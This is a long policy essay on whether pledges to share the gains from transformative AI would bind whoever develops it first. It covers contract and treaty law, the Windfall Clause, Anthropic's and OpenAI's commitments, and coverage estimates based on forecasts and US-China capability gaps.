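# When the first developer or state to reach advanced AI has not promised to share its gains

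## What a sharing pledge is and whom it binds

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence. One of them, or a government, may eventually reach transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic and political effects are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Whoever gets there first could become richer and more powerful than any organisation in history. Several developers have promised to share the gains if they do, and researchers have drafted contracts and treaties that would hold them to it. But a promise binds only the party that makes it, so if a developer or state that has made no promise gets there first, the people who were counting on a share have no claim to one.

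A sharing pledge is a promise to give others part of the gains from advanced AI, made before anyone knows who will develop it first. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes sharing the inputs to AI (computing power, data, skilled people), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. Sharing money is probably the easiest of these to make a legal duty, since a court can check a payment more readily than "access". A developer or state that has accepted a given pledge is a signatory to it. An uncommitted actor is a developer, state or project that no sharing pledge binds, whether because it refused, was never asked, or did not yet exist when the others signed.

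### Four legal forms

A company can make a sharing pledge by announcing what it means to do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported that stockholders had yet to approve the plan and that nobody had settled who would choose the beneficiaries. Outsiders normally cannot sue over such an announcement, because a court will want to know to whom the company made the promise and what that person gave in return. American law has an exception called promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding when its maker should have expected someone to rely on it and someone did. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, cite a standard illustration in which a donor promises a university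 $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The university's decision to continue its fundraising campaign is enough to bind the estate. Humanity, unlike the university, is not an identifiable recipient with a campaign to point to, and it is hard to see who would sue on its behalf.

Writing the promise into a company's charter gives it more force. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the passage of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that commits the company to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors must weigh that purpose against profit. The people it is meant to help cannot sue to enforce this duty, because Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a minimum stake do so. Those shareholders have little financial reason to enforce a promise to give away their own money. For nonprofits, the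 power to enforce usually lies with state attorneys general, who have poor incentives to use it, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. OpenAI's Charter, despite its name and its line about a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, is a statement of principles on the company's website and belongs with the announcements. Even a legal charter binds only the company that adopted it, not its rivals.

Unlike an announcement or a charter, a contract gives a counterparty the right to be paid. The developer signs with a named body, perhaps a trust set up for the purpose, and that body can sue if the developer does not pay. The doctrine of privity limits whom a contract can benefit or bind. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 in essence*, a student guide to English contract law, splits the doctrine into two rules. Someone outside a contract cannot sue for a benefit under it, and the parties cannot use it to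 impose a burden on an outsider. Parliament has loosened the rule on benefits. The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* describe circumstances in which an outsider may enforce a term, so a pledge under English law could let its intended beneficiaries sue.

A contract cannot impose burdens on anyone who is not a party to it, so a sharing contract does not bind a laboratory that has not signed it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc* (2002). An employee of the restaurant chain Waffle House had agreed to take disputes with the company to arbitration. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that polices discrimination at work, had made no such agreement, and it sued on his behalf. The Court of Appeals held that the employee's agreement limited what the agency could recover for him. The Supreme Court reversed,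 remarking that "it goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

A treaty in force binds its parties under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the agreement that codifies how treaties work. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and the state expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35), but its assent to a right is presumed unless there is some sign to the contrary (Article 36). So a treaty among thirty countries could grant every country a share of their AI gains, but it could not oblige a thirty-first country to share its own gains unless that country accepted in writing.

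A treaty rule can still bind outsiders once it has become customary international law (Article 38), which generally takes widespread and settled practice by states. A state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose (Article 18), though it does not yet have to do what the treaty requires.

The other parties to a treaty, rather than private citizens, normally enforce it, through diplomatic pressure or before a tribunal if the parties have accepted one. This is weaker than enforcement by a court judgment. But unlike the other forms, a treaty can make a laboratory pay even if it has refused every voluntary pledge, provided its home state is a party. A state that has joined must perform the treaty, and under Article 27 it may not use its domestic law as an excuse. If the treaty requires it to collect a share from AI developers,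 it has to pass the laws to do so.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is the most fully worked-out contract. O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI firms sign an agreement with a "distributor", a body that would receive the money and spend it for the common good. A firm would owe close to nothing until it earned a windfall, for which they suggest a threshold of pre-tax profit equal to 1% of the world's yearly output. The rates work like income tax brackets, each applying only to the profit within its bracket. The right-hand column shows what a firm would owe if its profits equalled 2% of world output.

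| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 0% (profits do not reach this slice) |
| Total | | 0.209% |

A firm whose profits equal 2% of world output would owe 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a signatory that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they put world output at $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion that year. The share rises slowly as profits grow. A firm with profits of exactly 1% of world output would give away 0.9% of them, and one at 10% would give away about 18%.

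These are enormous firms by historical standards. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, too little to trigger a payment. When the proposal appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the 1% bracket, and the proposal identified no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

Several of the details are meant to stop a signatory from avoiding its obligations. Because the rates are marginal, total payments never jump, and a firm has no reason to hold its profits just under a threshold. Subsidiaries' earnings count towards the parent's. Tying the brackets to world output keeps them meaningful if AI makes the economy grow much faster. The 1% charge is partly for practice and partly to provide evidence of commitment, since a firm that has been paying for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

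A signatory might try to escape its pledge by selling its AI to a company that has signed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would itself count as profit. If the clause takes two thirds of what the AI is worth, it also takes two thirds of the price, so the seller's shareholders gain nothing by selling unless the buyer overpays. That seems right for sales, but it does not help with engineers who resign and found a new company, which would have no obligation to share its gains.

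The rates are illustrative, and the designers say an ideal version might look quite different. They also raise objections to the whole idea, including that no firm with a realistic chance of a windfall would sign and that investors might prefer firms that had not signed.

### Why the promise has to come early

While the race is open, every competitor has to consider what happens if it loses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a guaranteed 20% of the gains with a 20% chance of all of them. On average the two are worth the same. Most people, and probably most governments, would take the guaranteed fifth, because the first trillion dollars does more for them than the fifth trillion. Suppose, as a toy example, that a share *s* of the gains is worth √*s* to the party that gets it. Then the guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. The same party would still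 accept a fifth if its chance of winning were 40%, but would refuse at 50%. So once one party pulls clearly ahead, a bargain that suited everyone no longer suits the leader, whose signature matters most.

The cost of signing moves the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate it for a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of the 2060 windfall described above and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them costs $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year, which makes it a large but not absurd gift. If the chance rises to 50%, the same promise costs over $32 billion, even if the windfall is no closer.

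Corporate law also favours signing early. Delaware law lets directors give away company money only in reasonable amounts, and a gift of half a trillion dollars would not look reasonable to a shareholder who sued when it fell due. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had been valued at about $100 million earlier in the year. He later exercised them for more than $5.3 billion, an extreme salary for a firm of that size, but the grant was defensible given its expected value at the time. They add that shareholders would probably have about three years from signing to bring a challenge. A clause signed well before any windfall would be past that deadline when payment fell due. No court has tested these arguments on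 a contract this large.

Sharing pledges also have a safety argument in their favor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who must choose when to deploy a powerful AI that might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. When the winner takes everything, fear of losing pushes each rival to deploy early. If they will split the prize equally whoever wins, that motive disappears in the model and they go back to weighing the risk of a disaster. This result requires both rivals to have promised to share. If only one has, the other can count on a share if it loses, but the one that promised has no such guarantee and so has as much reason to hurry as before.

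### Coverage, and who is left out

Coverage is the probability that a sharing pledge binds whoever reaches transformative AI first. The coverage gap is the probability that the winner is not bound by one. Both depend on each contender's chance of winning, not on the number of signatures alone. If nine out of ten laboratories have signed, and the tenth has a 60% chance of winning, coverage is 40%.

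Even full coverage would leave a second gap, because the winner's promise may not extend to most of the world. In October 2026 Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If a binding pledge on those terms covered the eventual winner, a child in Kenya would still have no claim to a share. Treaties can exclude people in a similar way. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI project, would distribute the benefits among "participating member states", so countries that did not join the treaty would be excluded.

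Taxing the winner has the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it, and that the winning firms will probably be based in countries that are already rich. This is one of their main reasons for wanting a global distributor. One design they sketch is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend including everyone on moral grounds, among them that where a person is born is a matter of luck and that any invention depends on knowledge built up all over the world. If they are right, a pledge to compatriots alone falls short of what its maker ought to do, even though its maker legally owes nothing more.

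A signatory that wins and then refuses to pay differs from a winner that never signed, though the people who go without may not notice the difference. The distributor has a claim against the signatory under a contract, or the other parties do under a treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this claim could prove worthless, since the debtor would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might outspend, bribe or threaten its way past the courts. Their suggested defences include giving the distributor an ownership stake in the firm and access to any AI that would give the firm an edge in litigation. These defences would not help against a winner that never signed, because it owes no debt.

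## What leading developers have promised so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set aside stock worth tens of billions of dollars or more for public purposes. Neither has announced a contract that would let an outside body sue for a share of its profits. The table lists the main promises as they stood in early December 2026.

| Developer | Promise | For whom | Legal form | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
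| Anthropic | 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund | Not settled | Announcement; a subsidiary holds the shares | In practice, its own board |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their personal stakes | Causes they choose | Revocable personal pledges | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Extra shares to match those its staff donate | Charities | Written employee plan | Possibly the employees |
| OpenAI | A large stake for its foundation | Humanity, through grants | Property of a nonprofit | State attorneys general |
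| OpenAI | Help for a rival close to success | The rival project | Statement of principles | Nobody |
| OpenAI | A public wealth fund | The public | Policy proposal | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| SpaceX (Elon Musk) | One share per child | American children | Public statement | Probably nobody |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | No known sharing pledge | | | |

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, sets out the terms of the fund. The company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic sold shares to the public a month later. Its filing for the sale showed that it had contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Canelakes (2026) reported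 the contribution in *'Voluntary, revocable'* but did not mention the stockholder vote.

Because the promise is in stock, its value rises and falls with the company's. That suits a sharing pledge, which matters most if the company that made it wins. Suppose Anthropic one day paid all its profits to shareholders and the fund passed on its 5%. Leaving taxes aside, the fund would give away more than the Windfall Clause requires as long as profits stayed below about 1.3% of world output. Above that level, the clause would require more because of its 20% bracket, and at 2% of world output it would require roughly twice as much.

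The additional 2% grants could close that difference, depending on how Anthropic spaces the share-price milestones that trigger them. The technology news site TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so Canelakes puts the first milestone near $124.50. Anthropic has said it will disclose the later ones in the coming months. If each milestone is 50% above the last, a tenfold rise in the share price would pass five of them, and the fund could reach 15% of the shares. If each milestone instead adds half the baseline price, the same rise would pass eighteen, and the fund could reach 41%. Either way, the board can choose to add nothing, whereas the Windfall Clause's higher rates apply automatically.

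Anthropic has also not decided who will benefit. It mentions donations to established nonprofits, direct payments to "specific populations", and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Daniela Amodei, its president, had told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to help with "ensuring that everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity". The published terms do not require that, and a fund that paid only displaced American workers would satisfy them.

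Critics doubted from the start that Anthropic had made a binding commitment. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the move "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure".

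The transfer of shares, though valued at $74 billion, only partly answers Mittendorf's objection. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have moved from the company to its own subsidiary. An owner can normally direct such a subsidiary to hand its assets back unless the subsidiary's governing documents forbid it, and Anthropic has not yet published the details of the fund's governance. An LLC also does not have to spend anything, whereas American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their endowment each year, which would be about $3.7 billion for a fund of this size. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for giving money away.

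The nearest thing to a reply is in Anthropic's announcement, where the company explained that it chose an LLC over a charity so that it could move between different forms of giving. Mittendorf accepts that an LLC can do things a charity cannot, such as pay individuals directly. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* mentions a planned public-benefit report on progress towards its mission. The company can claim a tax deduction only once donated shares reach a public charity, so it gets no tax benefit from leaving them in the fund. These are reasonable grounds for choosing an LLC, but they do not give anyone outside the company a claim on the money.

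Pressure to pay would therefore have to come from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a narrower power. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the trustees wanted the fund to pay out and the founders did not, the trustees might be unable to replace enough directors to force a payout.

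Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation removes one obstacle. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's directors may have to weigh other interests, which should also make a very large gift easier to defend in court. But the board could still put off deciding whether to give, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public "becomes costly".

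### The founders, the staff and the 20% claim

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their personal stakes. The company repeated the promise in its filing, where it called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could withdraw without owing anyone anything. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, 50% more than the fund. The founders cannot yet sell or give away most of these shares, and may have to wait up to a year from the offering to do so.

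Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing their say over the company's controlling vote. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder keeps that say with as little as 2% of the shares he or she held at the offering. They would still have to part with the money, and the record of earlier technology fortunes is discouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks the sense of peril around AI may make this group of donors move faster.

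The promise to employees has more legal substance because it has identifiable recipients and written terms. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme under which the company matches donated shares, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares. An employee who gave away shares because the company had agreed to match them resembles the university that carried on with its fundraising campaign, and might have a claim if the company refused. But employees choose whether to give, and their gifts may then sit in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no annual payout requirement.

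Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting the new fund. KSL repeats the total without a breakdown, but the published share counts allow a rough estimate. The fund accounts for 5%. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, or 10% of the company, and their pledge to give 80% of those adds 8%. The employees' pledges and the company's match add a little under 5%. The total is close to 18%, which is consistent with the company's figure because the employee numbers are approximate. Without the founders' pledges, the total falls below 10%. If this estimate is right, the 20% claim depends heavily on pledges that the company's own filing describes as revocable.

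### OpenAI's foundation and its other commitments

OpenAI's largest commitment is the stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and dropped what remained of an earlier cap on investors' profits. It also received a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Later sales of stock to investors would normally dilute the 26%.

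A stake like this is more secure than a promise to pay, because the foundation already owns the shares and the law restricts a charity's assets to charitable purposes. The stake could also yield a very large sum. On the same assumptions as before (all profits paid out, no taxes, no dilution), a 26% holding would bring in more than the Windfall Clause until OpenAI's profits reached about 13% of world output.

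The weak point is how the foundation spends its wealth. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report a $1 billion commitment to expand its grantmaking in 2026, which is less than 1% of what its stake was worth a year earlier. A person in Kenya cannot sue it for spending too little or in the wrong places. State attorneys general seldom have much incentive to police charities, but those of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let the 2025 restructuring proceed. Reviewing that single transaction was easier than supervising decades of grants would be.

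OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The clause was meant to prevent a reckless race near the finish and does not mention money. It could even reduce the coverage of sharing pledges, because OpenAI would be lending its staff and computing power to a rival that need not have made one. A project that shared OpenAI's values would presumably want to spread the benefits, but it might have no obligation to do so. OpenAI would also decide whether a project qualified, and the rival would have little prospect of enforcing a promise made on a website in court.

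In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they own investments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also talked to lawmakers from both American parties about giving the public equity in AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax on "relevant companies" as one way to finance a universal basic income, according to Fortune (2026). These are all proposals for governments, and none obliges the company behind it to pay anything. A government that adopted one could, however, bind firms that have made no pledge, mostly for the benefit of its own citizens.

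### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

In October 2026, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reviewed the industry's plans for sharing its wealth. They described proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk, but none from Google, Microsoft or Meta. They mentioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, only as an example of a technology billionaire who runs his personal philanthropy through an LLC.

All three companies give money away and talk about the public good, but a grant programme of fixed size does not grow if the donor's profits multiply. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were never legally binding. None of the three is a public benefit corporation, so their directors would find it harder than Anthropic's to justify giving away half a trillion dollars. Meta also published the trained parameters of its Llama models, which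 let anyone with the right hardware run them but gave outsiders no right to later models.

Microsoft came out of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring with about 27% of the company, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI reached transformative AI first and paid dividends, Microsoft would receive a share of the gains comparable to the foundation's and could keep all of it. Anthropic's outside investors could likewise keep their share if Anthropic were first. Most of the gains not covered by the winner's pledge would go to shareholders who have promised nothing.

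SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI developer xAI, has published no contract to back Musk's offer of shares for American children. A company can easily drop a public commitment, as xAI did in 2024 when it gave up the Nevada benefit corporation status it had when Musk founded it the year before.

### No joint pledge

In the five years after O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause in 2020, no major developer announced that it had signed such a clause. The pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders have since made do not fit its design, because none gives an independent distributor a right to be paid.

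The leading American developers did not announce a joint sharing pledge in those years either, although they have shown that they can agree on a common text. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed to develop AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, but did not promise to share any of the profits.

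## How likely an uncommitted winner is

To work out coverage, take each actor's chance of reaching transformative AI first, multiply it by 1 if a sharing pledge binds that actor and by 0 if none does, and add up the results:

Coverage = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₙbₙ

Here *p* is an actor's chance of being first, *b* is 1 or 0, and the chances of all the actors add up to 100%. The coverage gap is the remainder. People disagree about the values of both *p* and *b*.

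### A worked example

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is a question on a public forecasting site that pools its users' predictions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. AGI might arrive before the economic upheaval that defines transformative AI, but its first developer would be well placed to profit from that upheaval. In June 2026, 78 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 33.1% chance, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% and "other" 10.5%. Two smaller options shared the remaining 8.4%. By October the number of forecasters had risen to 98, still far fewer than the roughly 1,900 who had forecast the date of the first general AI system on Metaculus.

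The table applies these chances to the promises described in the previous section, under different standards of what counts as binding.

| What counts as binding | Developers that qualify | Coverage | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract or treaty that gives an outside body a claim | None | 0% | 100% |
| The above, or shares that a charity already owns | OpenAI | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| The above, or shares that a company has moved to its own subsidiary | OpenAI, Anthropic | 48.0% | 52.0% |
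| The same, if Alphabet made a similar promise | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet | 81.1% | 18.9% |

The same forecast can therefore give coverage of zero or nearly half. The last row is hypothetical, but it suggests that Alphabet's signature would add more than anyone else's. Counting Elon Musk's offer of shares for American children would add xAI's chance of winning, which is at most the remaining 18.9%.

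Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that a Windfall Clause will have been activated by five years after AGI. That is consistent with the first row, although a clause could also remain inactive because no signatory had earned enough to trigger it.

Coverage can change even if no one makes a new commitment. In November 2025, forecasts on the same question were 34.6% for Alphabet, 21.2% for OpenAI and 18.2% for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies counted in the third row, then totaled 39.4%. The rise to 48% came almost entirely from Anthropic's improved prospects, and it could reverse as quickly. As a rough check, traders in the play-money prediction market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft 29%, Google 24% and Anthropic 12% that same month. They ranked the companies differently from the Metaculus forecasters, but their total of 41%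 for OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic was close to the Metaculus total for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The formula also gives a promise of 5% of a company's shares the same weight as a promise of 26%. Replacing each 1 with the fraction of the company that the promise covers gives 0.264 × 5% + 0.216 × 26%, or about 7%. So even under the more generous standard, promises would cover only about 7% of the winner's shares, averaged over all possible winners.

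### How far behind China is

None of these promises covers a Chinese developer, so the chance of an uncommitted winner depends largely on how likely China is to reach advanced AI first. Estimates of how far Chinese laboratories trail the leaders range from a few weeks to most of a year.

Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight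 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a Chinese model from June comparable to an American one from the previous December.

Other comparisons make the United States and China look almost level. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimates the lag at two to three months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, Caixin Global (2026) reported. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only one American model scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to AI Forecast Ledger's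 *The Wire* (2026).

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in months or as a percentage. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a seven-month lag equals roughly 8 points. The leading public model scored about 160 in July 2026, so 8 points is about 5% of its score. A seven-month lag and a 5% gap can therefore describe the same two models. Eight points is also about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the gap is larger than 5% may suggest.

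Easy tests make the gap look even smaller. When CAISI tested models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 97.8% and GPT-5.5 solved 98.7%. Scores that close to 100% leave almost no room for a difference to appear. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. An average over many easy tests will make almost any two good models look alike.

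Developers can also train for public tests, or report the ones on which they do well. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance and included unpublished ones, found a gap of eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also got different gaps from different tests for Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. It was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which is weighted towards short coding and agent tasks, and about five months behind on Epoch's index.

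The differences are larger on longer tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. But the lag seems to be shrinking even in this field. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*) that British government tests put leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

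The American advantage in computing power is much larger than any of these gaps. Wang puts it at roughly sevenfold and widening. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five American firms owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, about fourteen times the share owned by Chinese companies, which was just over 5%. Ownership probably overstates the difference, since Chinese laboratories also rent chips that others own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

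America has seven times China's computing power but is only months ahead, partly because following is easier than leading. A follower can see from the leaders' products which ideas work, and it can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. Both scaling01 and Wang think distillation explains some of China's progress, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how much. Distillation can keep a laboratory close behind, but it is much less help in getting ahead, because the laboratory in front has no stronger model to copy. The short lag is therefore weaker evidence that China might win than it first appears, and China's shortage of chips counts more heavily against it.

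A Chinese laboratory's chance of winning depends heavily on the size of the American lead. In a toy calculation where the lead when advanced AI arrives is normally distributed, with an average of seven months and a standard deviation of five, a Chinese laboratory wins about 8% of the time. If the average is three months, close to Zhang's estimate, it wins about 27% of the time. The standard deviation is a guess, loosely based on how much the lag has varied since 2023. The Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 18.9% to everyone outside the three leading companies, including xAI and Meta, so their estimate for China is at most 18.9%.

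### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they leave out models that laboratories have finished but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July scaling01 suspected that American developers were holding back stronger models because the legal rules for releasing them were uncertain. If that was right, Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with the models American developers were selling but was further behind the stronger ones they had not released.

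The estimated gap between American and Chinese models also depends on whether one looks backwards or forwards. Looking backwards, scaling01 estimated that American models had first matched Kimi K3 about five months earlier. Looking forwards, the analyst projected from the trend that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months. The projection could easily be wrong, but it is closer to what someone forecasting the race would want to know.

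Chinese laboratories could also be holding models back. Competition for users gives them a reason to release models quickly, but government interest in a model might give them a stronger reason to keep it secret. Public test scores cannot show whether they are holding models back.

Secrecy among the American companies affects coverage just as much. In July, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. Yet a month earlier, the Metaculus forecasters had given Google's parent company, Alphabet, the best chance of winning, presumably because of its money, chips and unreleased work. If ten of Alphabet's percentage points should have gone to Anthropic, coverage under the more generous standard would be 58% rather than 48%.

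### Newcomers

The winner could be a laboratory that does not exist yet and so has made no commitment. In June 2026, 41 Metaculus forecasters estimated how many new laboratories would become leaders before 2030 and within two years of their founding. They gave a 49.8% chance to none or one, 32.9% to two or three, and 11.9% to four or five, so they thought at least two about as likely as not. A laboratory can become a leader without winning, so these forecasts don't measure how likely a newcomer is to come first.

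New AI developers in China can come from unexpected industries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. The food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage partly reflects price, so this ranking doesn't mean Meituan has caught up with Google. But Meituan had become a serious developer before most people would have thought to ask it to sign a pledge.

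Whether a newcomer could reach advanced AI first depends on computing power. Most of the world's AI chips were still outside the top laboratories in the spring of 2026, so a rich entrant could in principle buy or rent enough. This may be getting harder, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A newcomer that found a much cheaper way to train AI would not need to match the leaders' spending, and this is probably the most likely way for an unknown company to win.

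### Governments and secret programmes

A government could win by taking over a company, directing several companies, or building its own laboratory. In December 2024, 69 Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that a nationalised organisation would develop the first AGI. In October 2026, the site's forecasters gave an 11% chance to a government project, a slightly different category. On an earlier Metaculus question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), the forecast for governments was 15% in July 2025.

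Specialists have given a much higher figure. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to suppose that a specified level of advanced AI first appears in the United States by 2035. On average the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, so they were far from sure. The estimate is higher partly because the group was thinking of much more than nationalisation:

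| Route to a US government-led winner | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium that the government leads | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalised company | 4% |
| Company that the government compels by law | 3% |

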